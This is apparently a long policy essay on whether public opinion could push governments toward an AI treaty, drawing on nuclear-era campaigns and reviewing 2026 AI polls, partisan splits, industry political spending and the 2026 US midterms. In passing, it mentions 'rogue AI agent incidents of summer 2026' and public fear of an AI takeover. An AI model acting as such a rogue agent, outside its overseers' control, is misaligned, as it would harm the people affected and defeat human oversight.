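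The superpowers wanted to keep the bomb even from their own allies. Many smaller states preferred to renounce it if their neighbours did too. Others relied on a powerful ally. Rosenthal and Stern explain in a chapter of BlueDot Impact's compilation that NATO and the American alliance with Japan gave countries security without bombs of their own.

In 1960 Kennedy feared that 10, 15 or 20 countries would be able to build nuclear weapons by the end of 1964. Nine countries have them today, and only three of those acquired them after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. South Africa dismantled its own bombs, and three former Soviet republics gave up the ones they had inherited. Many more countries could build nuclear weapons if they chose.

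It is hard to say how much of this the NPT achieved, because governments also controlled exports, imposed sanctions, and sometimes used force, as when Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007. The states that most wanted the bomb either stayed out of the treaty, as India, Pakistan and Israel did, or left it, as North Korea did in 2003.

A norm seems to have grown under the treaty. Sagan, who also worked on the survey experiments, argued in 1996 that the treaty changed how having nuclear weapons affected a country's standing. France joined the great powers when it tested a bomb in 1960, but by the early 1990s Ukraine risked joining the rogue states if it kept its Soviet weapons. Sagan allows that security and domestic politics also matter, and Ukraine was under heavy American and Russian pressure. But if he is partly right, a treaty written to serve national interests later made people think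 worse of proliferation.

The same bargain has weakened the norm against possession. The treaty sets no deadline for disarmament beyond "an early date", so the nuclear powers can always claim to be working on it. Other governments resent a rule that condemns new nuclear states but tolerates the old ones. NPT+, the AI proposal by Emery-Xu and colleagues, would face similar resentment.

### The freeze and the missiles of the 1980s

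The second wave of protest was larger than the first. In Western Europe, hundreds of thousands of people marched against NATO's 1979 plan to station new American missiles there from 1983 in answer to Soviet ones. In the United States, the nuclear freeze campaign asked both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. About a million people gathered in New York in June 1982 to support disarmament. Most states that held a referendum on the freeze that autumn approved it, and the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983.

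The campaign did not win a freeze. President Ronald Reagan opposed it, and in 1984 he won 49 of the 50 states against a Democrat who supported it. Large majorities told pollsters they favoured a freeze, but too few voted against Reagan over the issue. The European protesters also failed to stop the missiles, which arrived on schedule in late 1983. The Soviet negotiators then walked out of the talks.

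Four years later, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated all those missiles on both sides. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives the peace movement much of the credit. In November 1981, during mass protests in European cities, Reagan had proposed that neither side have any missiles of this kind. Wittner sees this "zero option" as a response to the protests, and he argues that peace activists also influenced Gorbachev's thinking. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf makes a more limited claim. In his research on American arms control policy, he finds that protest helped bring reluctant administrations to the negotiating table, partly by strengthening the members of Congress and officials who already wanted talks.

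Others credit Western firmness. They argue that the new missiles, which could reach Soviet territory within minutes, finally gave the Soviet Union a reason to trade away its own. If the protesters had stopped the deployment, they argue, NATO would have had little to offer in return. Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, also wanted to reduce military spending. In February 1987 he agreed to settle the issue of these missiles separately from the dispute over Reagan's plans for missile defence, and the talks then moved quickly.

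The timing suggests that Gorbachev was the immediate cause. The protests peaked between 1981 and 1983 and had shrunk by the time of the agreement. The zero option had been available for years, but earlier Soviet leaders had refused it, as some of Reagan's officials had expected when they supported it. The proposal had been made partly to calm the public, and it became hard to withdraw once Gorbachev accepted it. Reagan also disliked nuclear weapons and did not want to withdraw the offer.

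Both accounts can therefore be partly right. Protest probably influenced what the United States offered, while deployment and a new Soviet leader explain why the offer succeeded. The movement failed in its main campaigns but contributed to a treaty different from the one it had demanded. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of violating it, and there were no protests on the scale of the early 1980s to save it.

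### A treaty written to create stigma

By the 2010s many governments had lost patience waiting for the nuclear powers to keep their promise to disarm. They worked with the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition of activist groups, on a treaty that did not need the nuclear powers' consent. They followed the example of the land mine ban, whose supporters had emphasised what the weapon did to people and gone ahead without the United States. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It bans possession as well as use and took effect in January 2021.

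The supporters knew that no nuclear power would sign soon. They wanted the treaty to change opinion, so that banks would stop lending to manufacturers and voters in allied countries would question their reliance on American bombs. This reverses Miller's order, since the treaty comes first and the stigma is supposed to follow. E-International Relations reports that 53 states had signed by that October, when ICAN won the Nobel Peace Prize. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, and NATO governments also oppose the treaty.

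The same E-International Relations essay attributes the difference between nuclear and chemical weapons to history. Governments agreed in 1925 not to use gas and could later extend that agreement to possession. They attempted a complete ban on nuclear weapons in 1946, failed, and never agreed even on non-use. This explains why there was no legal foundation for a nuclear ban to build on, but the essay gives the missed opportunity too much weight. Gas was easier to give up because no great power had ever based its defence on it.

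More than seventy states have joined the 2017 treaty, which exceeds Finnemore and Sikkink's threshold of a third of the world's states. But nine governments own all the nuclear weapons, and the treaty cannot remove any weapons until at least one of the nine joins.

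## What the public wants done about AI, and how firmly

The nuclear freeze was popular in American polls, but few people based their vote on it, and something similar could happen with AI. Most Americans polled in 2026 wanted companies to develop AI more slowly or under stricter rules. But the size of the majority depended on the question, and very few people counted AI among their most important issues.

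### The polls of September 2026

Several pollsters asked about AI in September 2026, while the heads of leading AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, were calling for slower development. Between 13 and 15 September, the London firm Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico. Respondents could say that AI was already good enough and developers should pause to reduce the risks, or that developers should continue because of the significant benefits.

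Between 45.1 and 50.8 per cent chose the pause, depending on the country, and between 30.6 and 39.8 per cent chose to continue, according to IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). Only Britain passed 50 per cent, by less than the margin of error, so "about half" is more accurate than the majority reported by Digi24, a Romanian news site. In the United States, 48 per cent of 2,064 adults wanted a pause, 31 per cent wanted to continue and 22 per cent did not know, as The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports.

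Two American polls followed later that month. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September; 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast in the United States and 8 per cent said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86 per cent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Its sample was 1,202 adults, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarised another September poll as showing that respondents wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

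The share of people who say they fear extinction from AI depends on how strong a claim the poll asks them to endorse. Quinnipiac found that 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In the American part of the Politico poll, 63 per cent saw at least a "moderate" risk that AI would destroy humanity. But in an earlier poll, described in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), only 27 per cent of registered voters called human extinction from AI likely. Someone who puts the chance at one in ten could be concerned and call the risk moderate, yet still think extinction unlikely.

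### How the answer changes with the question

Some of the evidence comes from the Future of Life Institute (2025) and the AI Policy Institute, which both campaign for more caution in AI development. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports an AI Policy Institute poll from January 2025. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) and Fox News (2026) report polls conducted for Fox News.

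| What people in the US could choose | Date | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, slow down, or one of two other options | September 2026 | 30% stop, 47% slow down | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Pause to reduce risks, or continue for the benefits | September 2026 | 48% pause, 31% continue | The Blaze |
| Support for an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe | October 2025 | Just under two-thirds in favour | Future of Life Institute |
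| Ban the development of more powerful AI, or have no regulation | January 2025 | 48% ban, 18% no regulation | Transformer |
| Develop AI carefully, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | December 2025 | About 80% carefully, 20% rapidly | Balara |
| Coordinate with other countries, or act independently | May 2026 | 51% coordinate, 49% act independently | Fox News |

A campaigner could therefore truthfully say that nearly two-thirds of Americans have supported a pause, and an opponent could say that only 30 per cent want development to stop. The figures differ mainly because only some polls offer a milder option. In the Quinnipiac poll, most of those who wanted restraint preferred slowing down to stopping. Politico didn't offer slowing down, so people who wanted it had to choose between a pause, continuing, and "don't know". If the two samples held similar views, about 18 of the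 47 percentage points for slowing down in the Quinnipiac poll went to the pause in Politico's.

The Future of Life Institute's survey let people support both a pause and slower development. Nearly three-quarters also supported slow, heavily regulated development, so many must have supported both. The Politico question has a different fault, because its pause option included the claim that AI is already good enough. Neither answer fits well for someone who wants better medical software but fears superintelligence.

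Responses to the question about a ban are better evidence that people dislike having no rules than that they want a ban. When the same survey offered another choice, 73 per cent favoured compulsory safety measures with government approval before release, and 7 per cent favoured no regulation. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* likewise describes a nine-country survey in which people wanted rules rather than bans.

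Offering a neutral answer can change poll results. Nearly three-quarters of voters in a Quinnipiac poll opposed an AI data centre in their community, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found 49 per cent opposed, 21 per cent in favour and 30 per cent neutral. Many people who say they oppose a data centre may have no strong view about it.

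### Falling behind China, and agreeing with it

Voters preferred the careful option in the Fox poll from December 2025, but this doesn't clearly show that they aren't worried about losing a race with China. The option was described as managing risks to the United States, with no mention that caution might lose the country its lead. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reports a similar result from a 2024 AI Policy Institute poll, in which 75 per cent in each party preferred a careful approach over being first. That question described care as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so someone worried mainly about China could easily choose the careful approach.

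Politico's poll explicitly mentioned the risk of falling behind other countries. In Britain and Canada, 53 per cent would accept falling behind to put safety first. Nearly half of Americans who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 said the United States should not fall behind, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. Different people answered each poll, so comparing them does not precisely measure the effect of wording. But the results resemble those of the nuclear experiments, in which people became more willing to use the bomb when refusing to use it meant giving something up.

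People also rank the goals differently when they can rate each one separately. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about eight in ten Americans in the AP-NORC survey thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China. A treaty might satisfy both groups if China accepted the same limits, but none of these questions included that condition.

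A Fox News poll came closest to asking about an agreement, and voters split almost evenly. "Coordinate" could mean anything from sharing test results to admitting foreign inspectors, so the result could change considerably if people saw the text of an actual agreement. In a 2018 survey by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, many Americans saw no contradiction between investing in military AI to keep up with China and working hard to cooperate with it. If that is still true, the Fox result may be close partly because voters had to choose one.

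A proper experiment would show randomly chosen groups different versions of the same treaty. One group might read that China had accepted inspections, another that it had only promised to comply, and a third that the treaty would eliminate American jobs. The political scientists Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve ran a similar experiment on climate agreements in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. They found more support for agreements that cost less, shared the costs fairly, included more countries and imposed a small penalty on violators. People may judge AI treaties in a similar way, though a climate agreement does not require a country to give up a possible military advantage.

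Support for limits can also come from people who want their own country in charge. In the 2024 poll that TIME describes, half of voters wanted the United States to use its lead to enforce safety restrictions and tests that would stop any country from building a powerful AI system. Only 23 per cent preferred to race for a decisive advantage over China. But the Chinese government would probably not see American enforcement as an equal bargain.

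There is less evidence on Chinese opinion, and most of it concerns general attitudes. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, against 39 per cent of Americans. Ipsos surveys people in China online, and its sample is more urban, educated and affluent than the population. Some respondents may also be reluctant to criticise a technology their government promotes. Even if the figure is accurate, people who like AI products may support strict limits on the most dangerous systems.

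### Where American voters divide

Supporters of both parties worry about AI, but Democrats want more done about it.

| Position | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | Labow |
| AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity* | 72% | 61% | The Blaze |
| Developers should pause* | 58% | 44% | The Blaze |
| Opposed to an AI data centre in their community | 85% | 55% | WSHU |
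| The US should coordinate with other countries | About 60% | About 40% | Fox News |

*These rows compare people who voted for Kamala Harris and Donald Trump in 2024.

Some earlier polls found almost no gap between the parties. In January 2025, 47 per cent of Democrats and 48 per cent of Republicans preferred a ban on more powerful AI to no regulation. The polls' questions differ too much to prove that the parties have moved apart, but Republicans now have a reason to diverge from Democrats. After industry leaders called for restraint in September 2026, Trump described the warnings as a hoax, Digi24 reports. Even so, more of his voters wanted a pause (44 per cent) than wanted to continue (40 per cent).

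The partisan gap on international coordination matters more for a treaty than the gap on speed, because a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, which usually requires votes from both parties. If the Fox figures are right, a senator could campaign against an AI treaty in a Republican state without contradicting most Republican voters, although those voters also think AI is moving too fast.

Voters who are anxious about AI don't have an obvious party to turn to. In the AP-NORC survey, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither.

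### How much AI matters to voters

Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, for instance when they decide how to vote. Someone can consistently tell pollsters they support AI rules and still base their vote on the cost of living.

The clearest figures come from a poll Jain describes of 3,008 registered voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Only 6 per cent put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct but did not rank it that high. About 2 per cent both expected extinction and made AI a top issue, so most of the 6 per cent must have had some other concern, perhaps jobs or data centres.

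AI looks far more important when a pollster asks about it alone. Harbath reports in *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81 per cent of voters thought it essential or important for presidential candidates in 2028 to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. Voters could agree with this without saying which other issues matter less. A question in the Quinnipiac poll that WSHU covered has the same weakness. About seven in ten voters said they would be more likely to support a candidate who favoured guardrails.

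Suppose 1,000 people are voting and, on AI, 700 of them prefer the candidate who supports stricter rules. If 60 of the voters care enough about AI to decide on it alone, and they split in the same proportion, 42 will vote for that candidate and 18 against. The candidate gains a net 24 votes from a position that 700 people support. This could decide a close race, but it is a small reward for defying a party leader or a wealthy industry.

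AI has low salience in parts of Europe as well as in the United States. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to take a bigger part in AI policy, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. This survey and the one Jain describes came before the warnings of September 2026, so AI may have risen in the rankings since.

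### Why warnings of extinction have mobilised few people

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) uses the Seismic survey to argue that campaigners have chosen the wrong message. In 2023, AI scientists and executives signed a much-publicised statement about the risk of extinction, and others signed an open letter calling for a pause. Yet hardly anyone searched online for "AI extinction", and searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot.

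Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. People tend to avoid or dismiss reminders of their own death. They also underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of rapid AI progress seem unrealistic. And they engage more with dangers they can connect to their own lives, which is difficult with an AI takeover because nobody has experienced one.

A survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 tested which of 18 messages worked best. There were three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages chosen at random, and the person picked the most and the least compelling. On average, each person saw each message about three times.

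Of the six message themes, jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk was also last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. A message's theme mattered more than whether it emphasised danger, consensus or a personal story.

This method is good at ranking messages because people can't call all of them compelling. But one theme must come last even if every theme would persuade people on its own, so the result does not show that warnings about extinction have no effect. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but they measured which messages people found compelling, not whether they acted. In their focus groups, people who feared for their jobs often saw retraining as their own responsibility, so even the most successful theme may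 not lead to political action.

Nuclear protest supports part of Trippenbach and colleagues' argument, since fallout threatened people's own children. But the huge crowd that gathered in New York in 1982 feared nuclear war itself. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute such cases to memories of Hiroshima and the bombed cities of the Second World War, but nobody under 37 in that crowd had been alive during the war. Photographs and films may have made the danger vivid enough without personal memory, and the rogue AI agent incidents of summer 2026 could have a similar effect.

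The Contrarian's *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI* suggests another problem with talk of extinction. Research at the FrameWorks Institute, which studies how people understand public issues, found that many people think of AI as either inevitable progress or an unavoidable apocalypse. Those who believe a disaster is unavoidable have little reason to demand a law against it. Geoffrey Miller's campaign therefore has to persuade people both that superintelligence would be disastrous and that they can stop it.

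Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concentrating on jobs and children will make AI a prominent enough issue that people also demand protection against larger dangers. The risk is that a government responds with retraining schemes and age limits on chatbots. People who campaigned over chatbots might then stop once chatbots are safer for children, much as the movement against nuclear testing declined after the 1963 test ban.

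### What people expect of one another

People agree most broadly on what companies should do. Large majorities want independent safety standards, human control and more caution. This preference has been fairly durable. In a 2023 survey for the AI Policy Institute, 72 per cent of American voters wanted to slow AI down and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. The share saying that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69 per cent in April 2025 to 74 per cent in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

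Support for a complete pause is narrower and depends more on the alternatives. Support is weakest for international cooperation, which an agreement would need most. Americans are divided over working with other countries, and many Republicans would take risks to stay ahead. People who oppose data centres near their homes have a personal stake and may be more determined, but they would not necessarily support a treaty.

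A social norm depends on what people expect of one another, but pollsters mostly ask people for their own views, so none of these majorities is enough to show that a norm exists. To find out whether there is a norm against building superintelligence, pollsters would also have to ask people what they think their neighbours believe, and whether they would think less of a friend who took a job at an AI company.

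Some poll questions come close to measuring moral judgement. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 59.4 per cent of Americans at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology would "cross boundaries that should not be crossed", but 65.9 per cent agreed that it would let humanity "push beyond its current limits". Many people therefore seem to have agreed with both statements. Such mixed feelings are far from the revulsion that Miller wants. Quinnipiac also found that 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so.

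The Future of Life Institute's survey provides the best evidence that no norm against superintelligence yet exists. Most people wanted developers to pause, but a majority still expected someone to develop superhuman AI. Publishing the polls could show people that others also want a pause, but it would not persuade them that companies or foreign governments will hold back.

The rule that AI companies should submit to independent safety checks is closer to becoming a norm, because so many people support it and pollsters publicise that support. Even here, it is doubtful that people expect companies to comply, since 74 per cent of Americans have little or no trust in the people who run AI companies.

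## Whether governments act on public opinion

In October 1999 the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48, although polls that year had found that about four in five Americans supported it. Few Americans ranked the treaty among their main concerns, so senators could oppose it at little political risk. The large majorities who support AI safety standards will also need some way to put pressure on decision-makers.

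### How opinion could reach a treaty

Voters can influence AI treaties through elections, but only slowly. Only the president can negotiate for the United States, so a voter who wants an AI treaty gets one chance every four years to choose a candidate who supports it, and has to weigh that against everything else the candidates stand for. Leaders may act sooner if they fear how voters will react in a future election. The political scientist V. O. Key described latent opinion, meaning the reaction that leaders expect from voters who are not yet paying attention. A president might want an AI agreement because of how the public would respond to a disaster, even if hardly anyone is asking for an agreement now.

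Public concern can also put a subject on the agenda. The Blaze reports that in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. President Trump rejected the idea because he wanted the United States to lead the AI race. Even if such a bill fails, it can make other politicians take a position.

Ratification gives voters another chance to influence an agreement, but the US Senate's two-thirds rule favours opponents. Senators from 17 states can block a treaty, and the 17 smallest states contain less than a tenth of the country's population.

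The public can also pressure companies, which then lobby for rules. In the 1970s many Americans stopped buying aerosol sprays because the gases in them, chlorofluorocarbons, damaged the ozone layer, and the government banned most such sprays in 1978. In 1986 the chemical company DuPont endorsed international limits on the gases, a year before governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol. A company that faces restrictions at home has a reason to want its foreign competitors restricted too. DuPont also expected to sell substitutes, which AI companies could not do if a treaty banned superintelligence.

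Political leaders also influence public opinion. *Multilateralism and the Use of Force* (2020) cites research, including work by John Zaller and Adam Berinsky, on how people adopt the views of political leaders they trust. It also cites a dissenting study by Joshua Kertzer and Thomas Zeitzoff, who argue that people rely on their own values and on the people around them. The September 2026 polls are consistent with either view, because the heads of AI companies were calling for slower development during the polling. But those executives can't have created the majority, since most Americans already wanted slower development in 2023.

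### Experiments on people in office

If a policy matches the polls, the government may have followed the public, persuaded it, or reacted to the same events as the public did. Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2019), in *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, used an experiment to separate these possibilities. They asked current and former members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, to imagine that ten terrorists had come through a tunnel from Lebanon and that the government was considering an attack on their bases. One randomly chosen group read that more than 75 per cent of voters wanted the attack, and the other read that more than 75 per cent opposed it.

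In *Atomic responsiveness*, Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment about nuclear weapons. Participants imagined advising their president or prime minister after an Iranian chemical attack had killed thousands of soldiers and civilians. Some read that 81 per cent of the public supported a nuclear response, and others that 81 per cent opposed it. Smetana and colleagues compare their results with those of experiments by Tomz and colleagues, by Jonathan Chu and Stefano Recchia, and by Erik Lin-Greenberg.

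| Participants | Decision | Rise in support when the public was in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli legislators (Tomz and colleagues) | Attack bases in Lebanon | 16 points |
| British parliamentarians (Chu and Recchia) | Military patrols in the South China Sea | 19 points |
| US military officers (Lin-Greenberg) | Operations in Somalia | 15 points |
| US government employees (Smetana and colleagues) | Nuclear strike on Iran | 23 points, from 34% to 57% |
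| UK government employees (Smetana and colleagues) | Nuclear strike on Iran | 16 points, from 26% to 42% |
| British parliamentarians (Smetana and colleagues) | Nuclear strike on Iran | 16 points, from 19% to 35% |

These results are impressively similar, though some of the samples are small. The *Supplementary Information* to the Knesset study shows that 87 of the 288 people contacted replied, so each group had only about 43 people and the true effect could be much larger or smaller. About three-quarters of the respondents had already left the Knesset and no longer had a seat to lose. Smetana and colleagues had a sample of 103 British parliamentarians, and their result on Iran just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

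A 16-point effect means that public opinion changed the answer of roughly one participant in six. That could decide a close vote, but most participants would have given the same advice either way. Opinion also mattered less when the enemy had already used a nuclear weapon. In a scenario about retaliation against North Korea, Smetana and colleagues found a clear effect only among British government employees. Leaders who believe a rival is about to build superintelligence may similarly feel forced to act and give public opinion less weight.

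None of these experiments was about a treaty, and all of them described a public that cared about the issue and was mostly on one side. Officials also followed the public towards force as readily as away from it. So a public that wanted to beat China to superintelligence could push its government out of an agreement.

Tomz and colleagues also tested whether voters choose leaders by their foreign policy. Citizens in Israel and the United States compared invented parties or candidates whose positions and personal qualities varied at random. Security policy influenced their choices as much as economic and religious policy did, and far more than a candidate's gender, race or experience. But participants saw each candidate's security policy, whereas real voters may never learn where a candidate stands on AI.

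Outside experiments, officials also have to work out what the public wants, and they often get it wrong. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared surveys of 4,852 members of the foreign policy elite with surveys of 13,687 ordinary Americans from 2004 to 2024. The elites thought the public was more isolationist than it was. If that error extends to AI, American officials may underestimate support for an international agreement. In Britain, research that Heaton describes similarly found that politicians' assumptions about media influence seemed to shape foreign policy more than the coverage itself did. Some MPs apply a "Daily Mail test", imagining how a tabloid would present a policy before they decide on it.

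### Whose preferences policy follows

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found in a 2014 study that the preferences of middle-income Americans had almost no effect on policy once they controlled for the wishes of the highest-income tenth and organised interest groups. They took 1,779 survey questions about proposed policies, asked between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government adopted each policy within four years. When four in five affluent people favoured a change, the government made it about 45 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent when only one in five did.

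Critics replied that the middle and the rich seldom disagree. Using Gilens and Page's data, Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that the two groups wanted the same thing on about nine questions in ten. On the remaining 185 questions, the rich got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle 47 per cent. Omar Bashir argued that Gilens and Page's model was poor at detecting the influence of ordinary citizens because their views overlap so heavily with those of the affluent. Gilens and Page answered that people who get what they want only when the rich agree have no influence of their own.

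The dispute matters for AI because opinion on AI differs with income. In the five-country survey that Trippenbach and colleagues used, people with lower incomes were substantially more worried about AI's effects than respondents in general. Trippenbach and colleagues add that organised interests and institutions tend to decide policy on issues the public ranks low. On either reading of the American data, public opinion is less likely to influence policy when the public ranks an issue low and rich companies are on one side. Its chances improve when some of the money moves to the other side, as it did in 2026.

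### Why demand may fall once governments act

Wlezien proposed in 1995 that the public behaves like a thermostat. People have a preferred level of policy, *P\**, and compare it with the level they have, *P*. Their demand for more, *R*, is the difference:

*R* = *P\** − *P*.

When government does more, *P* rises and demand falls, even though nobody's preferred level has changed. American defence spending is the standard example. In the 1980 General Social Survey, well over half of Americans said the country spent too little on defence. By 1982, with President Reagan's build-up under way, fewer than a third said so.

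Suppose that on a scale of strictness from 0 to 100, the public wants AI rules at 60 and existing law provides 10, so demand for stricter rules is 50. If a domestic testing law raises the level to 40, demand falls to 20 and fewer people campaign for a treaty, just as many stopped campaigning after the 1963 test ban. Even a voluntary pledge, like the accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026, could reduce demand if voters mistook it for regulation.

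The preferred level can also change. If AI systems become more alarming and the public comes to want 80, demand rises to 40 again despite the new law. The model also depends on people noticing what their government does, and they are more likely to notice a war budget than reporting rules for software companies. A modest law may build the institutions a treaty needs, but campaigners who accept one first risk losing the public pressure for the treaty.

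### AI laws in Congress and the states

Before the release of ChatGPT, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank on an AI policy experiment in which they emailed more than 7,300 American state legislators. Some received a story about AI, some received expert information, and others received only background on the think tank. The researchers measured engagement by counting who followed the links or showed interest in a webinar. Stories increased engagement about as much as expert information did. This helps explain how campaigners get a legislator's attention, but a legislator who clicks on a link may not vote for a law, and the emails did not mention public opinion.

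The first big test in Congress came in 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The public disliked the ban, but so did many people with more direct access to senators. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected, partly to defend their own powers. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who led the effort to remove the ban, represents Tennessee, whose music industry had won a state law against AI imitations of singers. Opposition was also weaker than the margin suggests. A compromise had collapsed the day before, and once the ban was certain to fail, even its chief sponsor, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it.

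New York's RAISE Act, which legislators finalized in 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Most voters favour such rules. But Governor Kathy Hochul had insisted on changes that brought the act closer to an existing Californian law, and OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result. Public support may explain why New York passed a law at all, while the companies' preferences explain more of what it contains.

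Texas offers better evidence that a politician gave way to the public. In 2025, Governor Greg Abbott said that his state would be the centre of AI development. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that in 2026, as opposition to data centres grew, he announced that Texas would stop issuing new permits for them. He faced an election that November, and it is hard to think of another reason for such an abrupt change. The advocacy group Public Citizen then found that the state was still issuing some permits. A leader under pressure may announce a policy before carrying it out, and treaty inspectors exist to catch the same problem.

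### Industry money

AI companies and investors responded to the threat of regulation by funding super PACs, campaign groups that may spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two rival networks. Leading the Future, whose donors include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

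Their largest fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June 2026. The industry-backed Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

The networks' win rates are a poor guide to their influence. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that 41 of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed won seats, with two races still undecided, against 10 of 17 for Public First. But Leading the Future put much of its money into safe seats. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising an analysis by The Intercept, reports that only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Sledge (2026), the reporter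 behind that analysis, writes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the groups were changing tactics because both parties' voters had turned against AI.

Political spending can also scare legislators out of proposing a law, an effect that election results would not show. In the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, says this was the purpose of the spending. If so, the strategy was failing by autumn. Brockman reportedly withdrew a further $25 million gift in September, and the next month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

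### The midterm elections of November 2026

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping them. Democrats also took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from the Republicans on platforms that included tough positions on data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Abbott lost in Texas despite changing his policy.

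An NBC exit poll found that 23 per cent of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a major factor. This may be consistent with the earlier finding that only 6 per cent put AI among their two most important issues, because voters in an exit poll can call many things a major factor. Nazzaro and Frazin report that the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy mattered more. A voter who had already decided to punish Trump's party could truthfully add data centres to their reasons.

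The pattern of results also suggests a national swing. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) notes that the Republican senator Darline Graham lost in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline", but Democrats also won unexpected victories elsewhere that night. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) adds that most Republicans also opposed a data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republicans. A better test of AI's effect would compare Democrats who campaigned on data centres with Democrats in similar districts who did not.

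Local ballot measures are clearer evidence, because people voted on the question separately from choosing a party. Voters in ten states decided 41 measures on restricting data centres and sided against the industry in 40, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota. However, 21 of the measures were in Ohio, and Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that the measures ranged from outright bans to zoning and approval requirements. Places where residents were already angry were also the most likely to hold a vote.

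These votes could slow frontier AI development or move it elsewhere. Cato mentions that Google announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia. Moving a project elsewhere satisfies its neighbours but doesn't address the concerns of people who fear superintelligence.

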